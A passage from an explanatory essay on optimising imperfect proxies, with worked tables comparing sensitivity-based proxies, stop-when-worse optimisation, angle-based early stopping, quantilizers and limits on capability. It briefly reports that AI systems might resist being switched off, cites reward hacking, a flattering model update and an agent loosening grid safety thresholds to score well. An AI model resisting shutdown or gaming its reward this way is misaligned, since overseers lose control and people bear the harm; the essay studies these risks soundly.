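Combining the two remedies solves this. Each proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds everything else fixed. In the example, the robot first evens out one attribute at 4 and the one at 7.21, which brings both to about 5.83. It then pairs each remaining 4 with a 5.83. After three proxies, all four attributes are at 5 and utility is at its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always converges to a best state under their assumptions.

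Neth objects that the procedure requires people to measure attributes they were assumed to be unable to measure. Any attribute may need to enter the proxy at some point, so people must be able to measure all of them. They must also know each attribute's sensitivity, which depends on true utility, and check that the robot isn't changing the attributes outside the proxy. If they could do all this, it isn't clear why they would need a proxy. In the case of M and H, for example, the most and least sensitive attributes are the only ones, so the "proxy" is simply combined utility.

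The objection is strongest for something like community well-being, which nobody knows how to measure. It is weaker for qualities that people can judge, but not all the time. An editor can't mark every headline a program considers, but could review a sample each month and say whether accuracy or clicks now deserve more effort. Choosing which attributes to put in the proxy requires knowing only the order of the sensitivities, although the proxy must still trade off those attributes correctly. The robot must also change things slowly enough for a monthly review to be useful, and must not interfere with the reviews.

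Neth adds that the result relies on Compactness, which excludes utility functions with a lower limit. This seems a minor problem here, because replacing utility x + y with the logistic function of x + y, which has such a limit, multiplies every sensitivity in a given state by the same number. The order of the sensitivities stays the same, so the procedure would take the same steps and reach the same state.

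### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's own suggestion, which he calls "chill optimization", requires less knowledge. People start with the best proxy they can think of and watch whether things are getting better or worse overall. If things get worse, they stop, look for a better proxy and start again. They don't need to measure any particular attribute or know how much utility has changed. OpenAI roughly followed this pattern when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update.

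Neth's method guarantees only that people avoid a long decline in utility, and only if they notice the decline. If utility falls from the first step, they end up slightly worse off than they started. They may also stop at a temporary dip and miss a later improvement.

The peak is hard to notice because utility changes very little around it. Suppose the recommender reaches its best state, with all four attributes at 5, and then keeps moving resources into revenue and engagement quality.

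| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Combined utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 19.5 |
| 6.5 | 2.78 | 18.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |

Someone who stops slightly late loses very little. But the decline speeds up, and by the time revenue and engagement quality reach 7, the whole gain since the start is lost. If the effects take a year to become visible, the system may be near the bottom of the table before anyone sees a problem.

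People may also be unable to stop using a failing metric. Neth mentions legal and institutional reasons for this, and the possibility that an AI system might resist being switched off. He cites some evidence of such resistance in language models, although it's unclear how much is role-play. He still thinks this problem is easier to solve than constructing the best proxy for every state.

### Stopping at a calculated point

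Karwowski and colleagues offer a stopping rule that can be applied without observing the true reward. It requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

Training first moves straight in the proxy's direction, but has to turn away from it by some angle φ when the path reaches the boundary of what is possible. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the opposite side of the proxy, at an angle of φ + θ from the path. It is therefore certain to keep rising only while φ + θ is less than 90 degrees. The proxy's own progress reveals φ, because a path that has turned further away gains less proxy reward for the same distance. The rule is to stop when

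proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × the gain when moving straight in the proxy's direction.

The same geometry applies to the quarter circle. At λ = 0.2, the angle between M and M + λH is about 11.3 degrees. Suppose an optimiser moves along the circle towards the highest M.

| Limit on the angle, θ | M where it stops | H where it stops | Combined utility at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
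| 5° | 0.996 | 0.087 | 1.014 |
| 11.3° | 0.981 | 0.196 | 1.020 |
| 30° | 0.866 | 0.500 | 0.966 |

The rule stops exactly at the best point if the angle is correct, but a cautious limit of 30 degrees makes it stop so early that people would have been better off maximising M.

Karwowski and colleagues tested an early-stopping rule in a setting where true reward had dropped in 19.3% of cases, and the rule prevented every drop. But it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. Most runs would never have had a drop, so stopping them early could only do harm. They recommend the method mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

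Choosing θ, the limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, also requires some knowledge of the true reward. One proposal is to estimate θ from the amount of training data or from a limited number of expert judgements. If the actual angle is larger than θ, the true reward can fall as far as it would with no stopping rule. Another proposal is to collect more information about the true reward when the stopping point is reached, refine the proxy and continue. This would reduce the reward lost by stopping early, and people would need to provide new judgements only when the existing ones ran out.

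### Drawing at random from the top fraction

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, starts from a base distribution of options that people already trust, such as the headlines their own writers would produce. It ranks the options by score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random, in proportion to the original probabilities. It doesn't need an angle or any measure of H.

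*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an exact definition of a quantilizer that also covers ties. If an option has probability P(x) under the base distribution, the quantilizer picks it with probability at most P(x)/q. Expected harm is the sum of each option's harm multiplied by its probability. So for any measure of harm that is never negative, including harms nobody has thought of, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

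Suppose one in 10,000 headlines by the site's writers would lead to a lawsuit costing $1 million, so the expected cost is $100 per headline. With q = 0.1, the expected cost is at most $1,000 per headline. If libellous headlines get the most clicks, a program that maximises clicks over all possible headlines would pick one every time, at a cost of $1 million per headline.

A quantilizer limits how much more common each option can become, which makes it stricter than the KL penalty on language models. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer can make a very rare answer at most ten times as common, while the KL penalty can let it become a billion times as common.

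*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares choosing at random to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, even if we can't tell whether any particular apple is. Satisficing, which means taking the first option that passes some threshold, doesn't offer the same assurance, because the first apple to pass might be the rotten one.

The guarantee is of little use when costs are common. If a headline's cost is the number of marks it falls short of 100, the average cost across the five headlines is 36. A quantilizer that keeps the top two of the five (q = 0.4) therefore guarantees an expected cost of at most 90, which is worse than the cost of 80 from running A. Its actual expected cost is 60, the average for A and B, but accuracy plays no part in its choice.

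The guarantee also weakens over a series of choices. If a program draws from the top tenth ten times in a row, a particular sequence of ten actions can be up to 10 billion times as likely as under the base distribution. This matters when the harm comes from a combination of actions, such as ten changes to a computer system that are individually harmless but together disable a backup.

People still have to supply the base distribution and q. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how an agent could adjust its threshold as it learns. If the base distribution is people's past behaviour, a small q leads to better options but can make rare harms much more common, while a large q changes little.

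### Limiting capability

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a more general reason for limiting an optimiser. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent capable enough to maximise a fixed proxy does worse than one that acts without any information, unless the designers specify what they want in more detail than is practical. Their example is a program that maintains the software for an energy grid and earns reward for reducing outages, most of which are protective shutdowns. An incompetent program would struggle to get any change accepted, but a highly capable one could reduce the number of outages by loosening the safety thresholds.

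They also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from a random mix of the policies that looked best before it knew anything about the world or people's preferences. It then raises its proxy reward subject to a KL penalty for moving away from this mix. However little information the designers can convey, some proxy within that limit, combined with some penalty strength, leads to a better result than the starting mix. This requires only that the policies in the mix sometimes differ in how good they turn out to be.

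The earlier example of one disaster among a million options can show how this happens if half of the ordinary options are now worth 0.8 to people and the other half 0.9. The score is still wrong only about the disaster, and k is still the optimisation pressure.

| Pressure, k | Chance of the disaster | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.850 |
| 50 | 0.03% | 0.899 |
| 100 | 4% | 0.862 |
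| 200 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

At k = 50, the agent has learned to prefer the better ordinary options but almost never finds the disastrous one. The proxy is useful at this level of optimisation, even though maximising it would be disastrous.

The theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and penalty exist. It doesn't identify them, and the improvement could be tiny. A proxy already in use, such as a click count, might not help at any pressure. The theorem does refute the claim that an imperfect proxy is necessarily useless, but people would still need an independent check on the results to find the right pressure.

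### What each method costs when the proxy was good

All these methods can lose something when maximising the proxy would have been fine. The table compares λ = 0.5 with λ = 0. At λ = 0, people care only about clicks and headline A is the best. The two methods that need a starting point begin at D.

| Method | Choice at λ = 0.5 | Shortfall | Choice at λ = 0 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise clicks | A | 20 | A | 0 |
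| Require at least 60 marks | B | 3 | B | 3 |
| Let the editor choose from the frontier | C | 0 | A | 0 |
| Keep accuracy exactly where it is | D | 15 | D | 30 |
| Add clicks step by step, and go back if things get worse | C | 0 | A | 0 |
| Pick at random from the top two | A or B | 11.5 | A or B | 1.5 |

In the two methods with no shortfall in either case, someone judges the headlines and acts on that judgement. The table is based on the assumption that these judgements are correct, and it excludes the time they take. The other restrictions are fixed in advance, so their drawbacks apply whether or not the clicks were misleading.

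A quantilizer gives up more of the score as the number of options grows. If the score is exact and normally distributed, the best of 1,000 options is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 for a random pick from the top tenth and 2.67 for one from the top hundredth. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects both quantilizers and satisficers to have a "significant performance cost", because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere, and doubts that they are worth it. It is more positive about training that ignores distant consequences, which can prevent multi-step reward hacking while preserving performance over shorter periods.

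Whether a quantilizer is worth using depends on how bad the worst outcomes are. Picking from the top tenth instead of maximising gives up about 1.5 standard deviations of M per decision. If maximising carries a 1% chance of disaster and the quantilizer's chance is negligible, the quantilizer is worth using only if the disaster would be at least as bad as losing about 150 standard deviations of M. A misleading headline is unlikely to be that bad, but a blackout caused by disabling an energy grid's safety thresholds could be.
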